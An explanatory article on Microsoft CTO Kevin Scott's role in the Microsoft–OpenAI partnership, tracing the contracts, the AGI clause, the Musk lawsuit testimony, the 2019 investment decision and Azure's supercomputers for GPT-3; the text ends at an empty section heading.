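# Kevin Scott's role in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

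## Kevin Scott, the two companies and the contracts between them

Kevin Scott is the chief technology officer of Microsoft. He and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, led the company to invest in OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Under the partnership, Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, and OpenAI has supplied Microsoft with AI models to build into its products. The first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion; by early 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion. Many of the details stayed private until Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. The case went to trial in 2026 and put internal emails, slide decks and depositions on the public record.

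Scott dropped out of a doctoral programme in computer science to join Google about a year before it went public. There he built machine-learning systems for search and advertising, and for a while ran the one that predicted which ads people would click, according to his interview in Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024). He left to help build AdMob, a mobile advertising company that Google then bought, and later ran engineering and operations at LinkedIn. After acquiring LinkedIn, Microsoft named Scott to the new post of chief technology officer in January 2017, reporting to Nadella (Microsoft, 2017). He gained formal responsibility for AI later. *Kevin Scott to Succeed Harry Shum as AI, Research EVP at Microsoft* (Brody, 2019) reported that he would add the post of executive vice president of AI and research in early 2020, and by June 2023 his title was executive vice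 president of AI and chief technology officer. When Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman to run its consumer AI products, Nadella told staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that Scott remained in charge of overall AI strategy, including partnerships. Scott was still chief technology officer and a close adviser to Nadella in May 2026, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft’s AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella’s Leadership Team* (2026).

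### A nonprofit with a computing bill

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, funded by donors and without shareholders. It needed a great deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. A laboratory can buy and house the chips itself, but it is usually quicker to rent them from a cloud provider, a company that builds data centres and sells time on the servers in them. In 2015 Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, trailed the market leader, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

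OpenAI first bought cloud computing far below the list price, a discount that providers sometimes give prominent customers whose names attract others. An internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 put OpenAI's deal with AWS at $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, a discount of 80%. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the deck among more than 200 documents from the Musk case. The AWS contract was up for renewal that September, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer. Altman told Musk by email that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. In return, according to its slides, Microsoft hoped to gain a reputation for leadership in AI, a "halo effect" for the launch of Azure's GPU service, and a new audience of developers and startups. Microsoft and OpenAI announced the deal in November 2016, two months before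 Scott became Microsoft's chief technology officer.

In June 2017, within a year of the Azure agreement, Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, an executive in Microsoft's cloud business, estimated the expense and told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Microsoft would not subsidise that much computing, so OpenAI took the project to Google. Microsoft had no contractual means of keeping OpenAI from a competitor.

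### How a nonprofit took investment

A nonprofit can accept gifts and it can borrow, but it cannot sell shares or pay out profits, so it has nothing to offer an investor who wants a return. OpenAI's answer in 2019 was a capped-profit company, a new business that sat beneath the nonprofit and remained under its control. Investors put money into the business and could share in its profits, but only up to a fixed limit. With a cap of ten times, for instance, someone who put in $1 million could eventually receive up to $10 million, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. (The tenfold figure is only an illustration.)

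Scott first heard of the structure over dinner with Altman in 2018. He testified that he found it "surprising and interesting" and had never seen one like it, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was more skeptical. She wrote to Nadella, Scott and others on 14 July 2019, days before the companies announced the investment, that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more by selling it Azure services than from any capped return on the investment. For that reason, the cloud rights in the contracts are at least as important as the size of each investment.

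### The contracts from 2016 to 2026

The table's terms up to 2023 come mainly from GeekWire's reading of the court documents. The companies published their own summaries of the last two agreements. OpenAI (2025) covers the October 2025 agreement. Microsoft's summary and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* both cover the April 2026 agreement and give the same terms.

| Date | Money | Cloud rights | Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exit terms |
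|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | $50 million of compute over three years, in Altman's words a donation | Azure as primary cloud | None reported | Three-year term |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option on a second billion | Azure exclusive | Commercial licence | AGI clause: a declaration by OpenAI's board ends access to later models |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion, undisclosed until January 2023 | Azure still exclusive | Commercial licence continues | AGI clause continues |
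| January 2023 | $10 billion | Exclusivity reaffirmed | Broad licence to all technology from the term of the deal | AGI clause continues; rights to earlier technology outlast the partnership |
| October 2025 | Stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion; OpenAI commits to a further $250 billion of Azure services | No right of first refusal on new computing; developer access to the models still exclusive to Azure | Models and products to 2032, including those made after AGI | An independent panel must verify any AGI declaration |
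| April 2026 | Microsoft keeps its shares; OpenAI pays it a share of revenue to 2030, up to a total cap | OpenAI may sell on any cloud; its products reach Azure first, with an exception where Microsoft cannot support them | Models and products to 2032, non-exclusive | AGI clause gone |

The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023 add up to exactly $13 billion, the total that GeekWire gives for Microsoft's commitments. That total therefore doesn't include the option on a second billion as a separate sum. Presumably the 2021 agreement absorbed or replaced the option.

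Microsoft's cloud rights were strongest from 2019 to 2023. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had to use Azure as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and that the companies reaffirmed this term in 2023. According to Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*, both companies told the FTC that this agreement was separate from the investment, but several of the FTC's other sources contradicted them. The companies' account is hard to believe because exclusive cloud rights were part of what Microsoft received for its first billion dollars.

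By 2025 Microsoft's exclusivity had weakened into a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new computing work before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that also included the $250 billion purchase commitment. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. Microsoft still had exclusivity over the API, which outside developers use to connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) dates the amended agreement that ended this exclusivity to 27 April 2026. AWS then moved quickly to offer the models on its own platform.

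The October 2025 agreement also converted Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's capped profits into a shareholding, which was 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds and about 27% after them. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became a minority shareholder in it. The 2019 agreement had given Microsoft the right to approve such changes to OpenAI's structure.

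Each company had been paying the other a share of some revenue. The April 2026 terms ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage until 2030, unless they reach a cap first.

### The AGI clause

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI was founded to build AGI. Under its contracts with Microsoft before October 2025, if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to later models.

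The clearest public statement of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology comes from Microsoft's *AI Discussion with Amy Hood and Kevin Scott* (2023), a conversation the two held for investors in June 2023. Hood raised a concern she had heard from investors, that Microsoft did not own the technology its AI products depended on. Scott answered that Microsoft had "a very broad license" covering all of OpenAI's intellectual property, meaning the models and the methods behind them, for as long as the deal ran. Hood went further, saying that the licence was perpetual and that even if the partnership ended, Microsoft would keep its rights to all the intellectual property "up until AGI".

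Those last three words could mean either that Microsoft would permanently keep whatever OpenAI had developed before AGI, or that all of Microsoft's rights would lapse on the day AGI was declared. The first reading is much more likely because it fits both the word "perpetual" and GeekWire's account of the old terms, in which Microsoft stood to lose future models. Hood was trying to reassure shareholders and had good reason to make the licence sound durable, so her mention of the limit is good evidence that it was real.

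If OpenAI's board had declared AGI on 1 July 2024, and the declaration had stood, Microsoft would have kept its licence to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and to everything older. Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants built into its software, could have kept running on those models. The clause dealt with technology, and there is no sign that it would have cancelled Microsoft's claim to capped profits.

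Microsoft would have lost the rights to the system that prompted the declaration and to every later model, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It would probably have lost its exclusivity over older models as well. OpenAI's summary of the October 2025 agreement describes exclusive IP rights and Azure's exclusivity over the API as existing terms that continue "until Artificial General Intelligence", which implies that they already ended there. A rival cloud company could then have sold access to GPT-4 alongside Microsoft, and to its successors, which Microsoft could not have sold.

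The damage would have grown with time. Scott told the Goldman Sachs conference in September 2024 that a major advance in frontier models, the most capable of their day, arrived every couple of years, and that Microsoft's copilots typically used such a model for most of the interesting work. On that schedule, Microsoft's products would have been about one generation behind by 2026. The obvious remedy would have been to train a replacement in-house, but the contract may have prevented that. OpenAI's October 2025 summary lists as a new provision that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", so the earlier terms must have restricted it in some way.

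The clause was awkward for Microsoft because OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, decided whether AGI had been reached, and AGI has no agreed test. If OpenAI wanted to be free of Microsoft, its largest investor, its board had a reason to declare AGI early. Microsoft also had an incentive to dispute any declaration, even a well-founded one.

The October 2025 agreement removed most of the clause's effect. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify it, and even then Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. Less valuable terms still depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's access to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would stop paying the revenue share once the panel had verified AGI.

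Under the April 2026 terms, a declaration has no such effect. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 either way, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft gave up exclusivity in the same agreement, so OpenAI can now license the same models to Microsoft's competitors.

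## From scepticism in 2018 to the $1 billion recommendation in 2019

In January 2018 Kevin Scott told colleagues that he wasn't sure what Microsoft would get out of putting more money into OpenAI. In June 2019 he asked Microsoft's board to invest $1 billion in it. The public documents are incomplete, but they are enough to trace his objections and see which ones he dropped.

### The emails of August 2017 to January 2018

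Microsoft was already losing money on OpenAI when Altman asked for a bigger deal. Under the 2016 agreement, OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, which would explain why Altman described the deal as a $50 million donation. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, which quotes the internal emails at length, reports that OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for GPU time that Azure listed at $1.15. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive who dealt with Altman, wrote that the company had projected a loss of $15 million over three years, and that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half that time.

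On 11 August 2017 Nadella congratulated Altman on a win by OpenAI's Dota 2 system. Later that month Altman proposed moving on to the game's five-against-five version, which he guessed would take $300 million of computing at list prices. OpenAI could pay for only part of it. Jason Zander rejected the deal as a "non-starter" after estimating that it would cost Microsoft about $150 million.

Altman returned with a smaller proposal, a partnership with Microsoft's Xbox division in which OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits OpenAI wanted. Microsoft therefore passed up a chance to get some access to OpenAI's technology for at most a twentieth of the $1 billion it invested two years later. This was probably a smaller mistake than it sounds, because Altman was offering help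 with reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that suits games, and OpenAI had not yet built the language models that later made it valuable.

Nadella raised the subject again on 10 January 2018. He relayed Musk's belief that OpenAI was close to a big breakthrough in AGI, and he thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or outside partners. He complained that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing that helped its own work.

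Scott was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and had seen little marketing benefit so far. He wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning that any other company's chips would have served OpenAI just as well. A supplier in that position can compete only on price, so Microsoft could expect to keep OpenAI only while it offered the deepest discount. Scott listed some developments that might change his mind but thought none of them likely. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, agreed. He had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an AGI breakthrough.

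Scott feared that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure in public. Zander described a more serious worst case, in which OpenAI moved to Amazon and then produced a major innovation that Amazon would share in. He argued that before refusing, Microsoft should be convinced that OpenAI would never produce valuable technology that gave its cloud partner an advantage.

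Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) presents the wish to keep OpenAI from Amazon as the other main factor in Microsoft's thinking. This concern was real but did not persuade Microsoft to pay. Scott conceded that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very fast and said he would love to have it recommending Azure, but he doubted that this alone was worth the price. By March OpenAI had left Azure for Google.

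### The email of March 2018

On 7 March 2018, after learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, Scott sent Nadella and others an email that later caused Microsoft trouble in court. He wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans". "Ideologically", he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

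Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by taking donations for a nonprofit and using them to build a business that enriched its leaders. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, a claim that generally depends on what the helper knew. Musk's lawyers cited the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was abandoning its mission, and argued that the company invested even though its chief technology officer had flagged the problem 16 months earlier.

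Scott gave his explanation on 13 May 2026. The Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that he was the first witness on the last day of testimony. According to GeekWire's report from the hearing, Scott said he had doubted OpenAI's standing to make the kind of commercial deal it was proposing, and had not been raising a larger question about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI, OpenAI had just left Azure, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, not Musk.

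Some of this is easy to believe. Scott had run engineering at LinkedIn, so Hoffman was the donor he was most likely to think of, and in March 2018 Scott had little reason to welcome more talks with a customer that had just gone elsewhere. But he wrote "donors", in the plural, and "ideologically" is an odd word for a doubt about legal standing. The two questions also overlap, because OpenAI's freedom to set up a business depended partly on the terms of its donations.

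Musk's lawyer challenged Scott's testimony that, when he wrote the email, he had no understanding of whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. The lawyer produced an earlier email to Scott in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. This weakened his testimony only slightly, because a laboratory can share its research without releasing its software as open source. Scott's own contrast between an "open" effort and a "closed" company is harder to reconcile with his testimony, since it implies that he had some idea of how OpenAI worked.

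The lawyer also asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal for compliance with nonprofit law. Scott didn't know, and said others had handled the legal work. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified the same day that the company's normal checks had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Microsoft maintained that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurance that the partnership would not violate anyone else's rights. If so, Microsoft's answer to Scott's question about the donors came at least partly from OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer.

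On 18 May, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had sued in 2024, and OpenAI argued that any harm to him dated from before 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form and never reached the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed automatically because it depended on the claim of breach of charitable trust (Local News Matters). The court therefore made no finding about what Scott meant or what Microsoft knew.

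Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality". It is unclear whether he filed the appeal. His prospects look poor, because the date by which he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that a party could appeal a ruling of this kind only in very rare circumstances.

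### What changed Scott's mind

By his own account, Scott's doubt about the donors did not last past 2018. Later that year he had dinner with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, at the Flea Street Cafe in Menlo Park. There he learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new capped-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. He also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and that Altman was leaving Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran, to lead OpenAI full time.

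If Hoffman was the donor Scott had been wondering about, the dinner answered Scott's question, though not for the other donors, including Musk. It also meant that Hoffman, a Microsoft director, would have an interest on both sides if Microsoft invested.

Hoffman's support removed an objection but gave Microsoft no positive reason to invest, which came instead from Google's work. Scott testified that after Hoffman's support the company still had "a substantial amount of diligence" to do. On 12 June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, about what OpenAI and two Google laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, had been building. The exchange became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

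In the public copy of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott admits that he was wrong to be "highly dismissive" of these laboratories while they were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". They had developed their own data-centre designs, chips, networks and software to support their ambitions, and they then used this infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Scott looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models and "got very, very worried".

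His example was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Its larger version has 340 million parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Although Microsoft had the design, it needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft finished, Google had spent about a year putting BERT into its products and working on larger models.

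Slow training accounted for only half of that year. Even with perfect infrastructure, Microsoft would have been six months behind, because Google had invented the model. Better data centres could have eliminated the training delay, but to close the other six-month gap, Microsoft would have needed researchers who invented such models themselves, or a partner who did.

Scott could already see the effect on Google's products. Models like BERT had raised Google's score by 10 percentage points on one measure Microsoft used to compare how well its own and competitors' search engines answered questions. Gmail's sentence completion was getting "scarily good". Scott wrote that Microsoft had very smart people working on machine learning in its Bing, vision and speech groups, but that the core deep-learning teams within those groups were very small and, even with more resources, would need time to learn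 to work at scale. He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning, a much longer lag than in the BERT example.

Black bars cover more than half of this email, including the opening, several other passages on the first two pages, and all of the third and fourth pages. The legible text contains no recommendation to invest in OpenAI and mentions the company only alongside Google's laboratories. The subject line links the email to the investment, and so does Nadella's message forwarding it to Hood that evening as a good explanation of "why I want us to do this".

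Scott's 2019 email is better evidence of his reasons than of when Microsoft decided to invest. Its subject line begins with "Re:", so he was replying in a discussion that was under way, and Nadella's note reads as if he had already made up his mind. Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) overstates the exchange's role by crediting it with ultimately kick-starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

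### The board memo and Gates's objection

The same month, Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. Scott wrote an appendix with much of the technical case. Pieced together from GeekWire's quotations and summary, the argument runs as follows:

1. Google has used its own AI training infrastructure to pull ahead, and Microsoft is "scrambling to replicate" the results.
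2. To catch up, Azure needs a "frontier AI workload", a computing job so demanding that it reveals what infrastructure to build. Google has one and Microsoft does not.
3. Microsoft could try to create such a workload with its own researchers, but "gaps in experience and talent" would make this "time-consuming and risky".
4. OpenAI has the experience and the talent, and would do its work on Azure.
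5. Microsoft should therefore invest in OpenAI.

OpenAI's demand for computing, which had been the problem in January 2018, was now one of the main attractions because Microsoft would get more in return for supplying it. Nadella had complained that the old arrangement brought nothing back to Microsoft's own work. The new one would bring exclusive cloud rights, a licence to the technology and, if Scott was right, knowledge of how to build AI data centres.

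Gates disagreed. In a deposition that GeekWire found among the court filings, Nadella said Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". This is a fairly strong objection to the third step. Microsoft could afford to hire researchers, and it would have owned whatever they made, with no AGI clause. It also had to build the infrastructure whichever course it chose. Nadella made that point when he forwarded Scott's email, and added that Microsoft would then have to make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. The BERT example also slightly supports Gates's view, because Scott blamed the six-month delay on infrastructure, not on a lack of talent.

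Scott's best reply was that small teams would need time to learn how to train large models, while Google, already a year ahead on BERT, moved on to the next ones. OpenAI's researchers had already learned much of this. That was a convincing reason to invest in OpenAI, but a much less convincing reason not to build in-house, because Microsoft could have tried to do both.

The argument also doesn't explain why Microsoft chose OpenAI, since any laboratory with large enough ambitions could have given Azure a demanding workload. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the other approaches of the time. A transformer is the type of neural network behind both BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. That conclusion was the riskiest part of the case, and it turned out to be right. The board approved the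 investment, and the companies announced it in July. OpenAI's later success shows that Microsoft picked a good partner, but nobody can say how a Microsoft laboratory with the same money and a 2019 start would have done.

### Who deserves the credit

Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision in the end. TIME gives Scott more of the credit. It wrote in 2023 that he "spearheaded" the investment, and quoted a podcast interview from that year in which Altman called Scott "most of the reason why we've wanted to partner with Microsoft". Altman said this had been so "from the very beginning", which cannot be literally true, because OpenAI signed its first agreement with Microsoft before Scott worked there, and in January 2018 Scott was arguing against spending more on OpenAI. Altman was also praising an executive of OpenAI's largest investor in the year it invested another $10 billion.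 His praise is still decent evidence that he saw Scott as his main ally at Microsoft after 2018.

The story arguably starts with Nadella and Altman rather than Scott. Within hours of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Nadella asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" He approached Altman about working together in 2016, and Altman brought the Dota 2 proposal directly to him in 2017. In January 2018, when Scott and Shum saw little in OpenAI, Nadella was at least impressed by how hard it was pushing.

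Scott was also not the first at Microsoft to see that a very demanding customer could improve Azure. Although Zander refused to pay for OpenAI's request, he had written in August 2017 that its scale would be "a good forcing function for the fleet", meaning that it would push Microsoft to upgrade its servers.

Scott turned that idea into a case for a $1 billion investment, citing Microsoft's failure to keep up with Google as evidence, and endorsed it before the board. Nadella had the authority to back him over Gates's objection, and seems to have wanted the deal before Scott made the case in writing. Scott's support was probably more persuasive because he had been one of the doubters 17 months earlier.

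## Azure as OpenAI's computing supplier, and Scott's public case for the arrangement

Scott wanted OpenAI on Azure because Microsoft could learn what to build by meeting its demanding computing needs. Under the arrangement that followed, Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which spends much of the money on Azure compute to train its models. Microsoft licenses those models for its own products and sells cloud customers access to them. Training also exposes weak points in the hardware, network and software, which Azure's engineers can fix in the next data centre. OpenAI can then train a larger model there, and the cycle repeats, costing more each time.

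Microsoft announced its investment in OpenAI in July 2019, and GeekWire reports that the companies had built their first AI supercomputer within six months. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on that machine and published its paper on the model in May 2020. In June it began offering GPT-3 to outside developers through an API that ran on Azure, and in September, 14 months after the investment was announced, it licensed the model to Microsoft.

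### Where the loop can break

Microsoft can run short of chips, buildings or power. In May 2024 Scott told Stratechery, a newsletter on technology strategy, that Microsoft was "doing crazy things" to find enough compute, and that he would spend more on data centres if he could. In a shortage, reserving GPUs for OpenAI leaves Microsoft with fewer to rent to other customers, but reserving too few gives OpenAI a reason to look for other suppliers.

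The customer can also leave, as OpenAI did in early 2018. Microsoft would keep the buildings and chips but lose the rental income and the information about what to build next. In a 2024 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Scott explained that a training environment takes a few years to build. Hardware for inference, or running a finished model for users, is easier to change because Microsoft can swap out some racks. Microsoft therefore has to commit to a training site long before it can be sure the customer will still want it.

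The most expensive failure would be a disappointing model, because Microsoft would have paid for the compute and have little to sell. Scott told Sequoia Capital that heavy speculative investment in infrastructure would probably end the way earlier infrastructure booms had. He was talking about companies that build near-identical frontier models, but Microsoft was exposed to the same risk. He had also told Stratechery that there was "relatively little downside" in having too much compute, which is true only while demand grows fast enough to fill the spare machines. Nadella was more careful, telling Stratechery that training compute comes in large steps but inference follows demand, so Microsoft could adjust to a downturn.

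### The first supercomputer and GPT-3

Microsoft announced the machine at its Build developer conference in May 2020, having built it with OpenAI for OpenAI's exclusive use. It had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores (general-purpose processors) and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft ranked it among the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world, although Lockwood notes in *Microsoft supercomputers* that the company hadn't submitted the benchmark score needed to place it on the official list.

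The network matters because GPT-3 is far too large for one chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the largest version of the Nvidia V100, the GPU OpenAI used, holds 32 gigabytes. OpenAI had to split the model across many GPUs that constantly exchanged results, and a slow network would have left them idle much of the time.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, give the compute for GPT-3's training. They count six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that produce a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to correct the parameters. For the speed of each chip, *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, assumes 28 trillion operations per second. The estimate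 then takes three steps:

1. Operations needed: 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³.
2. Speed of the machine: 10,000 GPUs × 28 trillion per second = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
3. Time: 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.12 million seconds, or about 13 days.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Carbontracker* (2020) uses the theoretical maximum for the fastest V100, 130 trillion operations per second, which would cut the time to 2.8 days. Real training runs are much slower because the chips spend time waiting for data. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the total energy use at 1,287 megawatt-hours, based on OpenAI's own measurements of the chips' speed and power. As a rough check on the time, at 350 to 400 watts per GPU, including cooling, 10,000 GPUs would have used that much energy in 13 to 15 days.

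The actual run may have lasted longer, since Brown and colleagues write that they trained on "part of" a Microsoft cluster. With half the GPUs, it would have taken 26 days. Training the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 in the same paper added about 14% to the compute.

Two weeks is less than 4% of a year, which left plenty of machine time for experiments, failed runs and later models. Even so, when Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, they decided that retraining the model would cost too much.

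The machine was also much more powerful than the hardware Microsoft had when it took six months to train its own copy of BERT. Brown and colleagues calculated that the larger version of BERT took about one six-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. At the same speed per chip, the new supercomputer could have done that much arithmetic in about half an hour. This comparison overstates the improvement, because much of Microsoft's six months presumably went on engineering, and a model that small wouldn't keep 10,000 GPUs busy. Still, the hardware gap that had worried Scott was much smaller by 2020.

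Scott wanted ordinary Azure customers to benefit too. In the May 2020 announcement, he compared the project to Formula 1, where carmakers develop technology that later appears in family cars, and said it was "making all of Azure better". Microsoft offered other customers the same kinds of chips and networks, and its software for training large models. But the announcement was publicity, and it included no measurements of how much Azure had improved because of OpenAI.

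### The GPT-3 licence and Musk's objection

On 22 September 2020 Scott wrote on Microsoft's blog that the company would "exclusively license" GPT-3. He promised that this would help Microsoft build an AI platform for everyone, from researchers to hobbyists. OpenAI's announcement that day (OpenAI, 2020) didn't use the word "exclusive". It described a licence for Microsoft's own products and services, with no effect on developers who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

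Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3* explains that only Microsoft could access and adapt GPT-3's underlying code. Developers using the API could send text to the model and receive text back, but they couldn't inspect it or run it on another company's computers. Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own software, and it also stood to gain from other users of the API, which ran on Azure.

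Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal was "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (CNN, 2020). The first charge was largely fair. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3, but Microsoft, its largest investor, was now the only outside company that could use the model without going through OpenAI's service.

"Captured" was an exaggeration. OpenAI still chose who could use its API, had received tens of thousands of applications for access, and could sell to Microsoft's competitors. But it depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing, and the licence gave it another reason to stay with Microsoft.

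### Scott's case for the partnership

Scott gave his fullest public explanations in 2024, after GPT-4 had made the investment look wise. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had a "very principled analysis" of how models became more general with scaling (training larger models with more data and compute), and experiments to back up its forecasts. Microsoft could therefore treat the $1 billion as the price of testing whether the next model would perform as OpenAI predicted. Scott said that both GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

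Brown and colleagues' results support him on GPT-3. As OpenAI increased the compute a further hundredfold, the model's error at predicting text kept falling along the expected curve, with only small deviations. But the curve can be used to predict only that error, not which tasks a model will be good at or whether anyone will pay for it. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, a record at the time. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing would score about 33%. The $1 billion was a bet that the models would be useful as well as that the curve would continue, and OpenAI had much less evidence about usefulness.

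Scott told Stratechery that Microsoft had "two or three options" in 2019, and that OpenAI was the fastest "in my judgment and then in Satya's judgment". It is doubtful that Scott reached that judgment first, since Nadella was the more interested of the two in January 2018. Nadella, also speaking to Stratechery, credited OpenAI with believing in large amounts of compute more firmly than anyone else, including people inside Microsoft.

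Scott also argues that large models are a platform that other people can build on. The systems he had worked on at Google each did one job, such as predicting clicks on ads. A company using that approach might need a hundred teams, each with its own data and model. With a large language model, the company can pay for one central training effort and use the result for translation, search, programming and much else. Stratechery suggested that the closest comparison was x86, the Intel processor design that ran most PCs, and Scott agreed.

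If models are a platform, it makes sense to concentrate spending on a few very large ones. Scott admitted to Sequoia Capital that Microsoft had been late to do this and had spread its AI money over too many projects. But concentrating spending also means Microsoft loses more if the model it depends on falls behind.

Scott also argued that progress at the frontier looks slower than it is because it comes in steps. According to Microsoft's transcript of the September 2024 Goldman Sachs conference, he told investors that a company first spends years building a giant supercomputer, and then a laboratory adapts its work to the machine and trains a new model. Between steps, people see only small improvements and conclude that progress is slowing. Some of Microsoft's own teams made this mistake. They tuned GPT-3 until it was 3% better on a benchmark and a little cheaper, and then GPT-4 made their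 work obsolete.

At Build in 2024, Scott had illustrated the steps with sea animals. The machine that trained GPT-3 was a shark, the next one was an orca, and the one then training an unnamed model was a blue whale. His estimate of a couple of years per step was slightly optimistic, since 34 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and 29 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The comparison also leaves out improvements that don't need a new supercomputer. Two days after the Goldman Sachs conference, OpenAI released o1-preview, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning for longer before it answered. That release still supported his larger point that progress wasn't about to stall.

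### The comparison with Intel and the question of dependence

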